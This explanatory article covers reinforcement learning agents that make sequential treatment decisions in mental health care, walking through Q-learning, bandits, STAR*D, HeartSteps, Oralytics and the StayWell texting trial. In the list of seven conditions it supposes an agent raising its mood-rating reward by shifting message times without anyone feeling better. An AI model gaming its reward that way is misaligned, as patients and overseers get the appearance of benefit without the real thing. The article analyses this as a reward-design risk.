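# Why mental health care is hard for reinforcement learning agents that make sequential decisions about people

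## How a learning agent makes decisions about a patient

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting and receiving a numerical reward based on the result. Over many attempts, it comes to favour the actions that bring the most total reward, including reward that arrives long after the action. The method's best-known successes are in games, robotics and navigation.

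Most artificial intelligence in medicine makes predictions, such as whether a scan shows disease or which patients will return to hospital. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reinforcement learning across healthcare, distinguishes systems that estimate what will happen from systems that must decide what to do. Mental health care seems to suit the second kind because treatment is a series of choices. A psychiatrist tries one antidepressant, waits, and adjusts the treatment. An app sends one exercise today and another tomorrow. A chatbot's answer affects what the person types next.

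An agent might send one text message a day for 60 days to an adult with symptoms of depression. Each message gives a short tip drawn from talking therapies, and three hours later a second message asks for a mood rating from 1 to 9. This example follows the StayWell trial, described in *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025). The agent learns from the mood ratings, but the programme's purpose is a lower PHQ-8 depression score after the 60 days.

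The PHQ-8 is a questionnaire on eight symptoms of depression, including low mood, poor sleep and tiredness. People rate how often each has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so totals range from 0 to 24. Researchers often treat 10 as the line between mild and moderate symptoms. The PHQ-9 adds a ninth item on thoughts of death or self-harm. The GAD-7 is a similar seven-item questionnaire for anxiety.

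The mood rating is a proximal outcome, a result that the agent can measure soon after a decision. The PHQ-8 score is the distal outcome, the lasting result that care aims to achieve. In phone-based programmes, the agent usually doesn't use the distal outcome in its calculations. *Reinforcement Learning in Modern Biostatistics* (2022) explains that designers optimise the proximal outcome and hope, based on existing knowledge of the condition, that the distal outcome will improve as a result.

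### State, action, reward and policy

Each morning the texting agent has a small record of the day of the week, the person's average mood over the past week, the kind of tip it sent last and when, and the number of days since it last sent each kind. This record approximates the state, the facts about the person and the situation that the next decision and its results depend on. The true state also includes facts missing from the record, such as last night's sleep, a quarrel at work and a new prescription.

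The action is what the agent does next. If it can send one of six kinds of tip in one of three time windows, or no tip, it has 19 possible actions. The reward is the mood rating. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from the information it has, such as "if last week's average was below 4, send a tip on coping with distress before noon".

The standard mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to reward $r$ and next state $s'$. "Markov" means that the future is assumed to depend only on the present state, not on how the person got there. This assumption is false for the texting agent if the state contains little more than last week's average. Someone whose average fell from 8 to 5 probably has a different week ahead from someone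 whose average rose from 2 to 5. Designers can include more history in the state, but the agent then has more situations to learn about.

To compare actions, the agent needs to know what each is worth over the rest of the programme. That figure is the Q-value. For a message on day $t$, with $R_t$ the mood rating that follows it,

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[R_t+R_{t+1}+\dots+R_{60}\mid s,\ a,\ \text{then policy }\pi\right].$$

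In words: the total of all ratings from today to day 60 that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards. (Where a programme has no fixed end, designers multiply later rewards by a factor slightly below 1, so that the sum stays finite.) The Q-values of the best possible policy obey a useful relation:

$$Q^{*}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[R_t+\max_{a'}Q^{*}(s',a')\right].$$

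The value of today's choice is today's rating plus the value of the best choice tomorrow, so an agent can learn without waiting for day 60. Suppose it is day 31 and the agent estimates the value of sending a morning tip at 180, which is 30 more ratings averaging 6. The person answers 7, and the highest estimate among the choices in tomorrow's state is 176. The sum is 183, three more than expected, so the agent raises its estimate by a fraction of the difference. If that fraction is a tenth, the new estimate is 180.3. This procedure, called Q-learning, carries the results of later days back to earlier choices, one day at a time.

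A contextual bandit is a simpler learner that drops every term after the first and picks the action with the highest immediate reward in the current situation. This can lead to a worse choice when messages have later effects. Suppose a soothing tip raises today's rating by 0.3 with no later effect, while a tip to start on a postponed task lowers today's rating by 0.1 but raises the rating by 0.2 on each of the next five days. The bandit always sends the soothing tip, whereas an agent with accurate Q-values sends the other, which is worth 0.9 in total. Bandits are still popular because estimating a message's effect on one rating takes far less data than estimating its effect on everything that follows.

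Neither learner can rely on always sending the message that looks best so far. If a tip on helpful thinking happens to come before two good days in the first week, the agent will keep sending it and never find out that a tip on exercise works better. The agent therefore has to explore, which means sometimes choosing an action that may not be the best in order to learn its effect. One crude scheme sends the message that looks best on nine days in ten and a random one on the tenth. Subtler schemes explore more where the estimates are less certain. With 19 choices and 60 days, the agent can try each choice only about three times per person, even before it tries to distinguish good weeks from bad ones.

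### Drugs, messages and conversations

The same vocabulary covers decisions that differ enormously in number and pace.

| | Drug sequences | App messages | Conversational replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | A few | Dozens to thousands | Dozens in one session |
| Time between decisions | Weeks | Usually hours or a day | Seconds |
| What the agent chooses | Continue, raise the dose, switch, add | Kind and timing of a message, or none | The wording of the next reply |
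| Usual target | Symptoms or remission at the end | Mood or behaviour soon afterwards | A rating of the reply, or further use |

Statisticians have worked longest on the first column, where a rule for choosing successive treatments is called a dynamic treatment regime. *Reinforcement Learning in Personalized Medicine*, a review across specialties, lists personalised antidepressant treatment among the applications. The best data for such rules come from sequentially randomised trials, which typically have two to four stages of treatment and randomise patients again at later stages. *Reinforcement Learning in Modern Biostatistics* illustrates the design with a weight-loss study in which everyone started with either an app alone or an app plus coaching. Those who lost at least half a pound a week continued as before, and the researchers randomised the others again, to either a modest or a more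 vigorous addition to their treatment. The design also suits depression, where patients could start on one antidepressant and, if they did not improve enough, be randomised to switch treatments or add another.

The analyst works backwards through such a trial. They first estimate which second treatment works best for each kind of patient who did not respond to the first, then which first treatment leads to the best final result if the second is chosen well. This is the Q-value relation above with two stages instead of 60. The analysis can show that the drug with the better result at week eight is the worse one to start with, which two separate trials of single treatments could miss.

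Most app messages belong to just-in-time adaptive interventions, which are programmes that use data from a phone or wearable sensor to decide whether, when and how to offer support in daily life. The matching trial design is the micro-randomised trial, which randomises each person many times between small interventions. *Personalizing digital mental health* (Figueroa, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed one with 373 adults. Every day for 60 days, the trial randomly assigned each person one of seven equally likely options (six kinds of tip, or none) and one of three equally likely time windows, for up to 22,380 randomisations in total. The analysis estimated the effect of a tip on the mood rating three hours later. Because the draw ignored the person's condition, the researchers could fairly compare days with and without a given tip, and could repeat the comparison for mornings and afternoons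 or for people in better and worse health.

Micro-randomised trials can also be small. In *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms*, Elmer, Wolf and colleagues (2025) tested prompts to contact friends or family on 25 people waiting for psychotherapy. Over 18 days, the participants completed 2,689 surveys and received 377 interventions. A micro-randomised trial provides evidence for designing a policy, but does not learn one as it runs.

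Conversational replies have no comparable trial design in common use. The possible actions are all the sentences the program could produce, so no one can randomise evenly across them, and each reply changes what the person says next. Chatbot developers therefore tend to reward single replies, using people's ratings.

### Learning from records and learning live

An agent can also learn either offline or online. An offline agent learns from existing data, such as health records or a finished trial, and takes no action while it learns. An online agent acts on real people and updates as they respond. The texting agent learns online, every morning. Work on drug sequences is mostly offline, because few ethics committees would approve an agent that tried out antidepressants on its own initiative.

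An agent that learns offline, from existing records, doesn't experiment on patients, but its data are limited to what clinicians happened to do. Online learning lets the agent gather data on exactly the choices in question, though patients are harmed if the options it tries turn out badly. Perera and colleagues caution that when a policy learned offline appears to beat existing practice in old records, it may have improved on past decisions or merely imitated flawed ones in a complicated way.

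"Reinforcement learning" has a second meaning in psychiatry that is easily confused with the first. Psychologists use the same equations to describe how patients learn from reward and punishment, so here the agent is the patient. *A Reinforcement Learning and Decision-Making framework for understanding Mental Disorders* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to explain depression, anxiety and addiction as disturbances in how people value options, select actions and evaluate outcomes. Such work may one day suggest better treatments, but it does not choose treatments for patients.

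Confusing studies of how patients learn with studies of agents that choose treatments makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In *Can reinforcement learning effectively prevent depression relapse?*, Byeon (2025) answers optimistically and includes a table of eight studies. One is a meta-analysis of how people with mood and anxiety disorders learn, another is an experiment on reward-based choices in depression, and a third applies a treatment-choosing method to hand deformity in rheumatoid arthritis. Based on the table's descriptions, none of the eight is a trial in which an agent chose treatments to prevent depression relapse.

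### How many such systems exist

*Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health* (van Genugten, Thong and colleagues, 2025) found few such interventions, and none was a learning agent. Van Genugten and colleagues searched nine databases in August 2023 and kept nine papers out of 1,419 distinct records. The papers described five interventions: two for bulimia and related disorders, and one each for depression, insomnia and stress in pregnancy. Four used decision trees. The one for depression, for example, asked people five times a day about stressful events, and if an event had set off brooding and the person was free to respond, it sent a matching exercise. The fifth intervention detected fasting and binge eating from a glucose sensor. The review classes all of these methods as machine learning, but reports that the decision rules did not adapt over time,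 either to the individual or across users. In the studies with a comparison group, symptoms fell further than with no treatment and about as far as with other active treatment.

Later searches found more studies. In *Effectiveness of just-in-time adaptive interventions for improving mental health and psychological well-being*, von Lützow, Neuendorf and Scherr (2025) searched in May 2025 and included 23 studies, 12 of them published in 2024 or later, with 2,563 adults in total. They classed only eight of the interventions as just-in-time adaptive interventions and the rest as a less adaptive type that responds to simple triggers. The pooled benefit over control groups was small, at 0.15 standard deviations. We can infer little about learning from it, because the pool mixes messages sent at fixed times with a few systems that use artificial intelligence to choose the timing.

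The newest count, in *Toward Participatory Precision Health With Co-Designed Recommendations* (Guan, Amara and colleagues, 2026), uses database searches from July 2025 and covers ages 10 to 25. It lists 61 interventions, 23 of them for mental health. Their rules typically trigger when a symptom score or stress rating passes a preset threshold. Van Genugten and colleagues included only interventions whose developers used the label, whereas Guan and colleagues included any that fitted the description, so the counts of five and 23 are not directly comparable.

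The systematic review *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* found 46 reinforcement learning studies on precision medicine and treatment regimes from 2014 to 2024, spread across diabetes and other hormonal disease, intensive care, cancer and behavioural health. None of these reviews counts learning agents in mental health separately, but they probably make up a small fraction of totals that are already small.

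### Seven conditions for learning

Part of the reason may be that the technology is new. But an agent of the kind described above also depends on seven conditions, and the texting example shows how each can be hard to meet.

1. Results arrive soon enough for the agent to credit them to particular decisions. The mood rating takes three hours. The final PHQ-8 score comes after as many as 60 messages.
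2. Measurements are accurate enough. A 6 on Tuesday has to mean roughly what a 6 meant last month, and the effect of a tip has to show through a person's ordinary ups and downs.
3. The agent sees results for everyone. People who feel worst may be the ones who stop replying.
4. Lessons carry over between people and between times, so that what helped one person in March is some guide to another person, or to the same one in June.
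5. Researchers can evaluate untried choices safely, from past data or from experiments that do not put patients at undue risk.
6. The reward stands for the person's good. Someone can rate the day an 8 because they avoided everything they feared.
7. The agent cannot raise the reward except by doing good. Figueroa and colleagues found slightly higher ratings, by about 0.09 points, when the day's message slot fell between 3 and 6 pm. An agent free to choose the hour could collect those points by moving its messages to the late afternoon, with nobody feeling any better for it.

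Mental health care strains all seven at once. None of these problems is unique to it. Cancer specialists also wait years to learn whether a treatment prolonged life, and people with diabetes also skip readings. The combination is hard because the obvious remedy for one problem tends to make another worse. Using the PHQ-8 score as the reward instead of daily mood brings the reward closer to what is good for the patient, but delays it until two months after the first decision. Asking for ratings more often shortens the delay but gives people more chances to stop answering. Pooling data from many patients makes the estimates more stable only if the patients respond alike, which is uncertain.

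## Delayed outcomes and deciding which action caused them

Two separate problems make it hard to tell which decision caused a result. One is delayed feedback, where the result of an action becomes known late, as with a drug that takes six weeks to work. The other is delayed effects, where an action changes what later actions can achieve. A drug with side effects so unpleasant that the patient refuses to try another has a delayed effect, even if the clinic hears about them the next morning.

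Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, define a bandit problem as one where the action has no influence on the next state, whereas in a Markov decision process it does. A contextual bandit can handle delayed feedback by logging who received what and updating when the results come in, which slows its learning but doesn't make it incorrect. But it ignores an action's delayed effects, and waiting for results doesn't change that.

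With antidepressants, outcomes are delayed and it is hard to tell which action caused them. Clinicians usually need several weeks, often four to eight, to judge whether a drug is working. An agent that started one new patient a day and waited eight weeks for each result would start 56 people on treatment before seeing the first result. If it judged sooner, it would abandon some drugs that were about to work.

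Credit assignment means working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later result. The texting agent has 19 possible actions on each of 60 days, which makes about $10^{77}$ possible sequences. Each person who finishes the programme supplies one sequence and one final PHQ-8 score, so no dataset could be large enough to compare the sequences directly. Every workable method breaks the problem into stages and assumes something about how one stage affects the next.

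### Working backwards from the last stage

With two treatment stages the method is short enough to write out. Let $H_1$ stand for what the clinician knows before the first treatment $A_1$. Let $H_2$ stand for all of that plus the first treatment and the response to it, and let $Y$ be the final outcome. Then

$$Q_2(h_2,a_2)=\mathbb{E}\left[Y\mid H_2=h_2,\ A_2=a_2\right],$$

$$Q_1(h_1,a_1)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a_2}Q_2(H_2,a_2)\mid H_1=h_1,\ A_1=a_1\right].$$

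The analyst first fits a regression that predicts the final outcome from the second treatment and the history before it. They then replace each patient's actual outcome with the one predicted under the best second treatment for that patient. A second regression predicts these replacement outcomes from the first treatment. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) demonstrates the procedure on 500 simulated patients. The patients' average outcome was 999. The predicted average rose to 1,059 if each patient received their best second treatment, and to 1,114 if they also received their best first treatment.

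Suppose drug A brings remission in 35% of patients at stage one, and the best follow-up treatment brings remission in 15% of the rest. Drug B brings remission in 30% at stage one, and the best follow-up helps 30% of the rest. The totals are

$$\text{A: } 0.35+0.65\times0.15=44.75\%,\qquad \text{B: } 0.30+0.70\times0.30=51\%.$$

An agent that looks one step ahead compares 35% with 30% and chooses A. Out of 1,000 patients, that choice leaves about 62 more people still depressed after two stages.

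The 15% and the 30% describe different groups of people. Drug A may make later treatment less effective, or it may cure the easier cases and leave the harder ones. Either way, the totals can be compared fairly if people were randomly assigned their first drug, because each total counts everyone who started on that drug.

A first treatment's value also depends on how well the second is chosen. Suppose the 30% after drug B comes from one follow-up treatment and the alternative helps only 8%, while after drug A both follow-ups help 15%. If clinicians picked the follow-up by tossing a coin, drug B's total would fall to 43.3%, below drug A's. Because the second equation takes the maximum over follow-up treatments, poor choices made later don't lower the value it gives drug B.

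Which drug is better also depends on the outcome being measured. *Optimising dynamic treatment regimens using sequential multiple assignment randomised trials data* gives a version of the equations that adds any benefit already gained at stage one to the best possible benefit from stage two. If each stage lasts 12 weeks, remissions last, and the reward is the number of weeks spent in remission, drug A is ahead at first because it brings more people into remission early. Drug B overtakes it about 34 weeks after the start. An agent with a six-month horizon would therefore be correct to choose drug A, and one with a one-year horizon would be correct to choose drug B.

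The method can give wrong answers even with perfect randomisation. Wang and Tom show that taking the maximum makes the true stage-one relation strongly curved even when stage two is a straight line, so the usual linear regression fits it badly. Errors at stage two also affect the choice of first treatment. Taking the maximum also tends to select estimates that are too high by chance. If two follow-up treatments are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, the higher estimate will be too high by 1.7 points on average. The error grows with more options, so a first drug followed by many alternatives looks better than it is.

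Psychiatric researchers have applied Q-learning to data from real trials. *Who will benefit from antidepressants in the acute treatment of bipolar depression?* applies two-stage Q-learning to a bipolar depression trial, using a single outcome measured after the second stage.

### The STAR\*D trial

STAR\*D (Sequenced Treatment Alternatives to Relieve Depression) enrolled 4,041 patients in the United States over seven years. All began with the antidepressant citalopram. Patients who did not reach remission could move to a second level of treatment, then a third and a fourth. The remission rates below come from Wiki Journal Club's summary of the trial, *STAR D*.

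| Level | Treatments | Remission at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Citalopram | 36.8% |
| 2 | Switch to bupropion, sertraline, venlafaxine or cognitive therapy; or stay on citalopram and add bupropion, buspirone or cognitive therapy | 30.6% |
| 3 | Switch to nortriptyline or mirtazapine; or add lithium or a thyroid hormone | 13.7% |
| 4 | Tranylcypromine, or venlafaxine with mirtazapine | 13% |

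Many people dropped out between levels. If nobody had, these rates would add up to remission in about 67% of patients. Only people whom the earlier treatments had failed to help took the later drugs, so the fall in remission rates from level to level doesn't mean that those drugs are worse.

Unlike in an ordinary trial, patients and their clinicians could rule out sets of options they found unacceptable, and the researchers then randomised each patient among those that remained. Psychiatric Times' *STAR\*D Starts to Resemble Practice* reports that the investigators wanted to preserve patients' role in real treatment decisions. In an editorial, the psychiatrist Craig Nelson called the lack of full randomisation at level two perhaps the study's greatest disappointment. Patients who had partly improved on citalopram probably preferred to add something to it, and those who could not tolerate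 it preferred to switch. Any difference in outcomes between switching and adding may therefore partly reflect differences between these patients.

A more basic problem for a learning agent is that the trial contains no evidence about which drug to start with, the choice in the example of drugs A and B, because everyone received citalopram at level one. The data can inform only what to do after citalopram fails, and even for that they are limited. *Learning Optimal Group-structured Individualized Treatment Rules with Many Treatments* reanalyses data from 1,407 patients at level two. To account for preference, it treats each combination of preference and treatment as a separate option, which makes 14 options with an average of about 100 patients each. It also assumes that whoever applies the rule can set a future patient's preference, but a clinician can only influence it.

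Pineau, Bellemare and colleagues (2007), in *Constructing evidence-based treatment strategies using methods from computer science*, used STAR\*D to illustrate how instance-based reinforcement learning can build a treatment strategy from a randomised trial. Methods of this type estimate the value of each possible next treatment from the outcomes of earlier patients with similar histories, without first choosing a regression formula. The work showed that a multi-stage trial can be analysed as a sequential decision problem, but it did not establish the best sequence of antidepressants.

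A strategy found this way would still need its own trial. Susan Murphy, a statistician and co-author of the Pineau paper, helped develop sequentially randomised trials. According to Psychiatric Times, she and her colleagues think that such trials help build a strategy but do not confirm it, and that one strategy may need several of them before a final test against alternatives. They also say that how long to wait for a response needs separate study.

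STAR\*D gave little reason to expect that better sequencing would help the average patient much. *The STAR\*D study* (2008), a clinical review, concludes that STAR\*D found no clearly best treatment, and Nelson noted the lack of differences between treatments at levels two, three and four. If the options at a level work about equally well on average, their order matters little on average, and an agent can improve on current practice only by learning which patients do better on which treatment.

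### When today's message weakens tomorrow's

In phone-based programmes, delayed effects often come from the messages themselves. Habituation means a person responds less to a message after receiving many like it. Burden is the effort and annoyance that messages cause, which can lead people to ignore them or delete the app. Either effect can make a message that helps today harmful over a month.

Researchers have studied this most closely outside mental health, in HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking. In its first trial, 37 inactive adults used the app for 42 days. Five times a day, if the person was available, the app sent an activity suggestion with probability 0.3. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) reports strong evidence that the suggestions had less effect on walking the longer people stayed in the study. That decline could also reflect the novelty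 of the app wearing off. The paper's more telling finding is that a suggestion seemed to work less well when the person had recently received many. Because the app chose at random with the same probability each time, the number of suggestions a person had recently received was largely due to chance.

An agent that takes account of the future should send a message only if the gain now is larger than the loss later. In symbols, with 1 for sending and 0 for not sending,

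$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,1]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,0]\;>\;\mathbb{E}[V^{*}(S')\mid s,0]-\mathbb{E}[V^{*}(S')\mid s,1].$$

The left side is the message's effect on the immediate reward. On the right, $V^{*}(S')$ is the highest expected reward the agent can collect from the next state onwards, so the difference is the future reward lost by sending the message. A contextual bandit treats the right side as zero. HeartSteps and Oralytics, a dental-care app, keep the simplicity of a bandit but use an approximation of this loss instead of zero.

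### Two ways to price a message

For the second HeartSteps trial, in adults with mildly raised blood pressure, Liao and colleagues had the agent track each person's "dosage" of recent suggestions. At each decision time, the agent multiplies the previous dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if the app has sent any suggestion since the last decision. With five decisions a day, a suggestion loses half its weight in just under three days. Every night the agent estimates how much another suggestion would reduce future walking at each level of dosage. To keep this estimate manageable, Liao and colleagues assumed that a suggestion affects the future only by raising the dosage, and that location, weather and the rest of the person's situation vary independently from one decision to the next, unaffected by the app's earlier actions.

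The agent then sends a suggestion with a probability equal to its confidence that the immediate benefit exceeds the penalty, limited to between 0.1 and 0.8 so that it keeps exploring. For example, if it estimates the benefit at 0.10 with a standard error of 0.05, it sends with the maximum probability of 0.8 when there is no penalty, about 0.66 when the penalty is 0.08, and about 0.34 when the penalty is 0.12.

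Oralytics sends prompts to people at risk of dental disease, with up to two prompts a day for 70 days. An electric toothbrush measures the proximal outcome, which is the number of seconds of brushing minus any seconds of excessive pressure, up to a maximum of 180. Trella, Zhang and colleagues, in *Reward Design for an Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, subtract a cost from this score whenever the app sends a prompt to someone who has had too many:

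$$C=\xi_1\,\mathbb{1}[\bar B>111]\,\mathbb{1}[\bar A>0.5]+\xi_2\,\mathbb{1}[\bar A>0.8].$$

Here $\bar B$ is the person's average brushing score over the past week and $\bar A$ is roughly the share of recent occasions on which they received a prompt, both weighted towards the latest days. Each $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The penalty starts for good brushers when they have been prompted on about half of recent occasions, because the designers expected prompts to annoy them sooner, and for everyone at about 80%. The designers planned to set both $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ to 100. A prompt to a good brusher who has recently had many would then have to add 100 seconds of good brushing to offset the penalty. Dentists recommend only 120 seconds in total, so the penalty almost rules out another prompt.

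HeartSteps also uses a simpler remedy for its other type of message, which asks people to stand up and move. To limit the burden, the research team set a target of 1.5 of these messages a day on average. Meng, Dempsey and colleagues judged that the system met the target well on average across 82 participants but not for every individual (*Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm*, 2025). A quota requires no estimate of later effects, but it doesn't account for whether a person is tired of messages or would welcome more.

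### What the shortcut costs

Ignoring later effects biases the agent's estimates, which means they stay wrong however much data it has. Suppose a message raises today's mood rating by 0.1 and lowers each of the next ten by 0.02. The net effect is −0.1, but a bandit will keep sending the message because it counts only the immediate gain. Including all ten later ratings removes this bias but adds variance, which is how much the estimates vary by chance. If the daily ups and downs are independent, the sum of 11 ratings has 11 times the variance of one, so the agent needs about 11 times as many observations to detect the net loss as to detect the equally large immediate gain.

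A penalty set in advance reduces the variance. Trella and colleagues decided against full reinforcement learning because 140 noisy decisions per person would not be enough to learn how each prompt changes the person's future state. The HeartSteps agent has to learn only one way a suggestion affects the future, and the Oralytics agent doesn't have to learn any. But bias returns wherever the penalty is wrong. The Oralytics penalty can never be negative, so it can't reward a prompt that helps someone form a lasting habit. This could matter a good deal in mental health, because a bandit already undervalues the tip to start on a postponed task, and a penalty for burden would make it even less likely to send that tip.

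The horizon also limits which outcomes the agent can take into account. According to Gazi and colleagues, discounting later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ roughly amounts to planning $1/(1-\gamma)$ decisions ahead. When Liao and colleagues chose the HeartSteps settings by simulation, $\gamma = 0.9$ performed best in all three rounds. That gives a horizon of about ten decisions, or two days, which is far too short to account for a user getting fed up and deleting the app six weeks later.

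The evidence that these penalties help comes mostly from simulations with the problem built in. In simulated HeartSteps trials, the agent collected more total reward than a standard bandit for 29 of 37 participants. But the simulator used the same dosage variable as the agent, and the agent also corrected for errors in predicting how much people walk without a suggestion, which the bandit did not. For Oralytics, the designers had brushing data only from people who had received no prompts, so they had to make assumptions about how users would habituate. They made simulated users less responsive at exactly the thresholds in the penalty formula. As expected, an agent with no penalty did worst in every version of the simulation. This result supports the formula only if real people habituate roughly as the designers assumed.

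Early results from real users of HeartSteps were less clear. Liao and colleagues looked at eight pilot participants and found that they took 125 more steps on average in the half-hour after a decision time than in their first week, before the suggestions began. There was no comparison group, so the suggestions may not have caused the increase. One participant who had responded strongly began to respond less around 10 July, but the agent did not substantially reduce its suggestions until 16 July. For another, the agent still sent suggestions with a probability of 0.2 to 0.4 after the estimated benefit fell below zero. Liao and colleagues concluded that the agent's penalty for sending suggestions needed improvement and started to revise it.

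Oralytics ran as a clinical trial from September 2023 to July 2024. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 79 people enrolled and that an engineering fault spoiled the data of seven. The trial showed that such an agent can run for months in a clinical setting. Everyone in the trial received the intervention, as *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) explains, so it could not establish that people brushed better than they would have without the agent. The team planned a randomised trial to follow.

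### Learning from an outcome that arrives sooner

The standard reply to delay is to optimise a proximal outcome and let the distal one follow. Whether it follows depends on how the message works. Suppose a message raises the proximal outcome by $m$, each point of that rise improves the distal outcome by $b$, and the message also changes the distal outcome by $c$ through other routes, such as burden or avoidance. Its total value to the patient is then

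$$bm+c.$$

An agent that optimises the proximal outcome ranks messages by $m$ alone. This gives the right ranking if $b$ is positive and $c$ is the same for every message or too small to change the order. Suppose $b=0.05$. A soothing tip with $m=0.3$ and $c=-0.02$ has a total value of −0.005, so it leaves the patient slightly worse off. A harder tip with $m=0.1$ and $c=0.01$ has a total value of 0.015, but the agent would choose the soothing tip because its $m$ is higher.

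For $b$ to be positive, raising someone's mood ratings with a text message must also relieve their depression, and the relief must last until the final questionnaire. People with milder depression give higher ratings, but this correlation doesn't show that raising the ratings has that effect. The formula also assumes that a point is worth the same to everyone. If a point matters more to someone who usually rates their days at 2 than to someone who usually rates them at 8, an agent that adds up points will put too much effort into the people who need it least.

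Brushing is a good short-term measure for Oralytics because better brushing prevents dental disease by a well-understood route. The HeartSteps reward is less reliable. It is based on the number of steps in the 30 minutes after a decision, so someone who takes their evening walk at noon instead will score well without walking any further that day. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) proposes a different reward for HeartSteps, the user's commitment to being active, with the step count as an intermediate outcome that leads to it. The agent can estimate commitment indirectly from how many times a day the user is active without a prompt. A survey measures it more directly, but surveys burden the user, as suggestions do. In simulations based on 42 participants, an agent that chose when to survey users collected less reward at first than one that never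 did, but gained reward faster later on.

Mood ratings are harder to justify as a proximal outcome than brushing, since nobody has established how much a better afternoon contributes to recovery from depression. Even a proximal outcome that looks identical to the distal one can mislead. In the example of drugs A and B, the agent that looked one step ahead optimised remission, which is what patients want, but measured it 12 weeks early. It chose the wrong drug because the first treatment changed what the second could achieve.

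Researchers can learn little about any one policy from the final PHQ-8 scores in a micro-randomised trial, because everyone in it receives a mixture of messages. To compare policies, they would have to assign each person at random to one policy for the whole trial and compare the scores at the end. That yields one result per person after two months, which is the delay that the proximal outcome was supposed to avoid.

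## Noisy outcomes and small effects

The StayWell team made this slower comparison between three versions of the programme, or arms, using PHQ-8 and GAD-7 scores. In the adaptive arm, the learning agent chose each day's tip and its time window. In the random arm, a computer picked both at random. The control arm received no tips, but it got the same daily request for a mood rating, reminders and short replies as the other two. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues expected the adaptive arm to improve most and the control arm least.

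The agent predicted each person's mood ratings with a separate regression model, which used nobody else's data.

### What the trial found

The team screened 1,717 people recruited through social media adverts and a service that matches patients to trials. They excluded 445 for failed phone checks or incomplete enrolment, 54 who later texted "Stop", and 97 in the adaptive arm who did not receive the agent's messages because of a coding error. That left 1,121 adults, of whom 949 had the final scores needed to compare symptoms.

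| | Adaptive | Random | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with final scores | 313 | 322 | 314 |
| PHQ-8 at the start | 11.52 | 10.89 | 10.91 |
| PHQ-8 at the end | 8.38 | 8.39 | 8.25 |
| Fall in PHQ-8 (95% interval) | 3.14 (2.61 to 3.66) | 2.50 (1.96 to 3.04) | 2.66 (2.10 to 3.22) |
| GAD-7 at the start | 10.56 | 9.81 | 9.95 |
| GAD-7 at the end | 7.62 | 7.71 | 7.77 |
| Fall in GAD-7 | 2.94 | 2.10 | 2.18 |

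Depression scores fell by about a quarter in all three arms. If the programmes were equally good, chance would produce differences between the arms at least this large 23% of the time (p = 0.234). For anxiety the figure is 5.3% (p = 0.053), just above the usual 5% threshold for significance. The random arm did no better than the control arm, so there is no sign that randomly chosen tips helped.

Scores on both questionnaires fell most in the adaptive arm, but they also started highest there, and the arms ended almost level. People who start with higher scores tend to see them fall further regardless of treatment. A rough correction for this reduces the adaptive arm's advantage over the random arm from 0.64 PHQ-8 points to about 0.4.

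The 97 exclusions are another reason for caution, because they all came from the adaptive arm and happened after random assignment. Without them, that arm would have had 475 people and the other two 377 and 366, although the trial was supposed to fill its arms equally. The arms also differed at baseline, when all 378 people in the adaptive arm answered a question about past use of mental health services but only 142 in the random arm and 196 in the control arm did. The team may have enrolled replacements for the 97 later, with a revised questionnaire. If so, the adaptive arm differs from the others in when people joined as well as in what they received.

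*A Text Messaging Intervention (StayWell at Home) to Counteract Depression and Anxiety* reports that the programme's second coding error, in StayWell's first phase, sent everyone random messages, and the team had to drop its planned test of the agent.

### The result in mild depression

After the main comparison showed no clear difference, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues split the participants by their starting scores. Among the 403 people who began with a PHQ-8 score below 10, scores fell by 1.18 points more in the adaptive arm than in the random arm (95% interval 0.10 to 2.26, p = 0.021). Among the 546 people with higher starting scores, the arms did not differ significantly (p = 0.664).

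The paper's discussion describes this as an advantage over both other arms, but its reported pairwise test compares the adaptive arm only with the random arm. The mild group improved by 0.47 points on average. If the control arm improved by that amount, the adaptive arm improved by about 1.1 points and the random arm got very slightly worse. Part of the gap between the adaptive and random arms may therefore come from random tips having no effect on people with mild symptoms.

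The team ran four such comparisons, for people with lower and higher scores on each questionnaire, and one reached significance. If the programmes were identical and the four tests independent, at least one would reach significance by chance about 19% of the time. The finding is worth testing in a new trial of people with mild symptoms, but it isn't evidence that the agent worked for them in this one.

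### Why the agent may have made no difference

Arévalo Avalos and colleagues offer two main explanations for the overall result. The first is that rating one's mood every day may itself be a treatment, since noticing moods and their triggers is a standard part of cognitive behavioural therapy. The control arm would then have been hard to outperform. The second is that the agent personalised too little. A model that learns from one person alone needs a lot of data from that person, and the team suggests that more training data, a longer programme or a model shared between participants might have helped. They add that unanswered mood prompts may have weakened the agent, and that they never checked whether people followed the tips.

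The message counts support the second explanation more strongly than the paper suggests. They look nearly the same in the two arms, although the paper reports greater variety in the adaptive arm's messages. In each arm, people received each of the seven options (six kinds of tip, or none) about eight times on average, and nobody received any option more than 18 times. Random draws would produce about that range. An agent that had learned that one option worked best for someone would have sent it much more often. The agent could still have matched tips to particular days or moods, which these totals wouldn't show.

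### Improvement without treatment

Some of the fall in symptoms would have happened without the programme, but the trial can't show how much, because every arm received the mood prompts.

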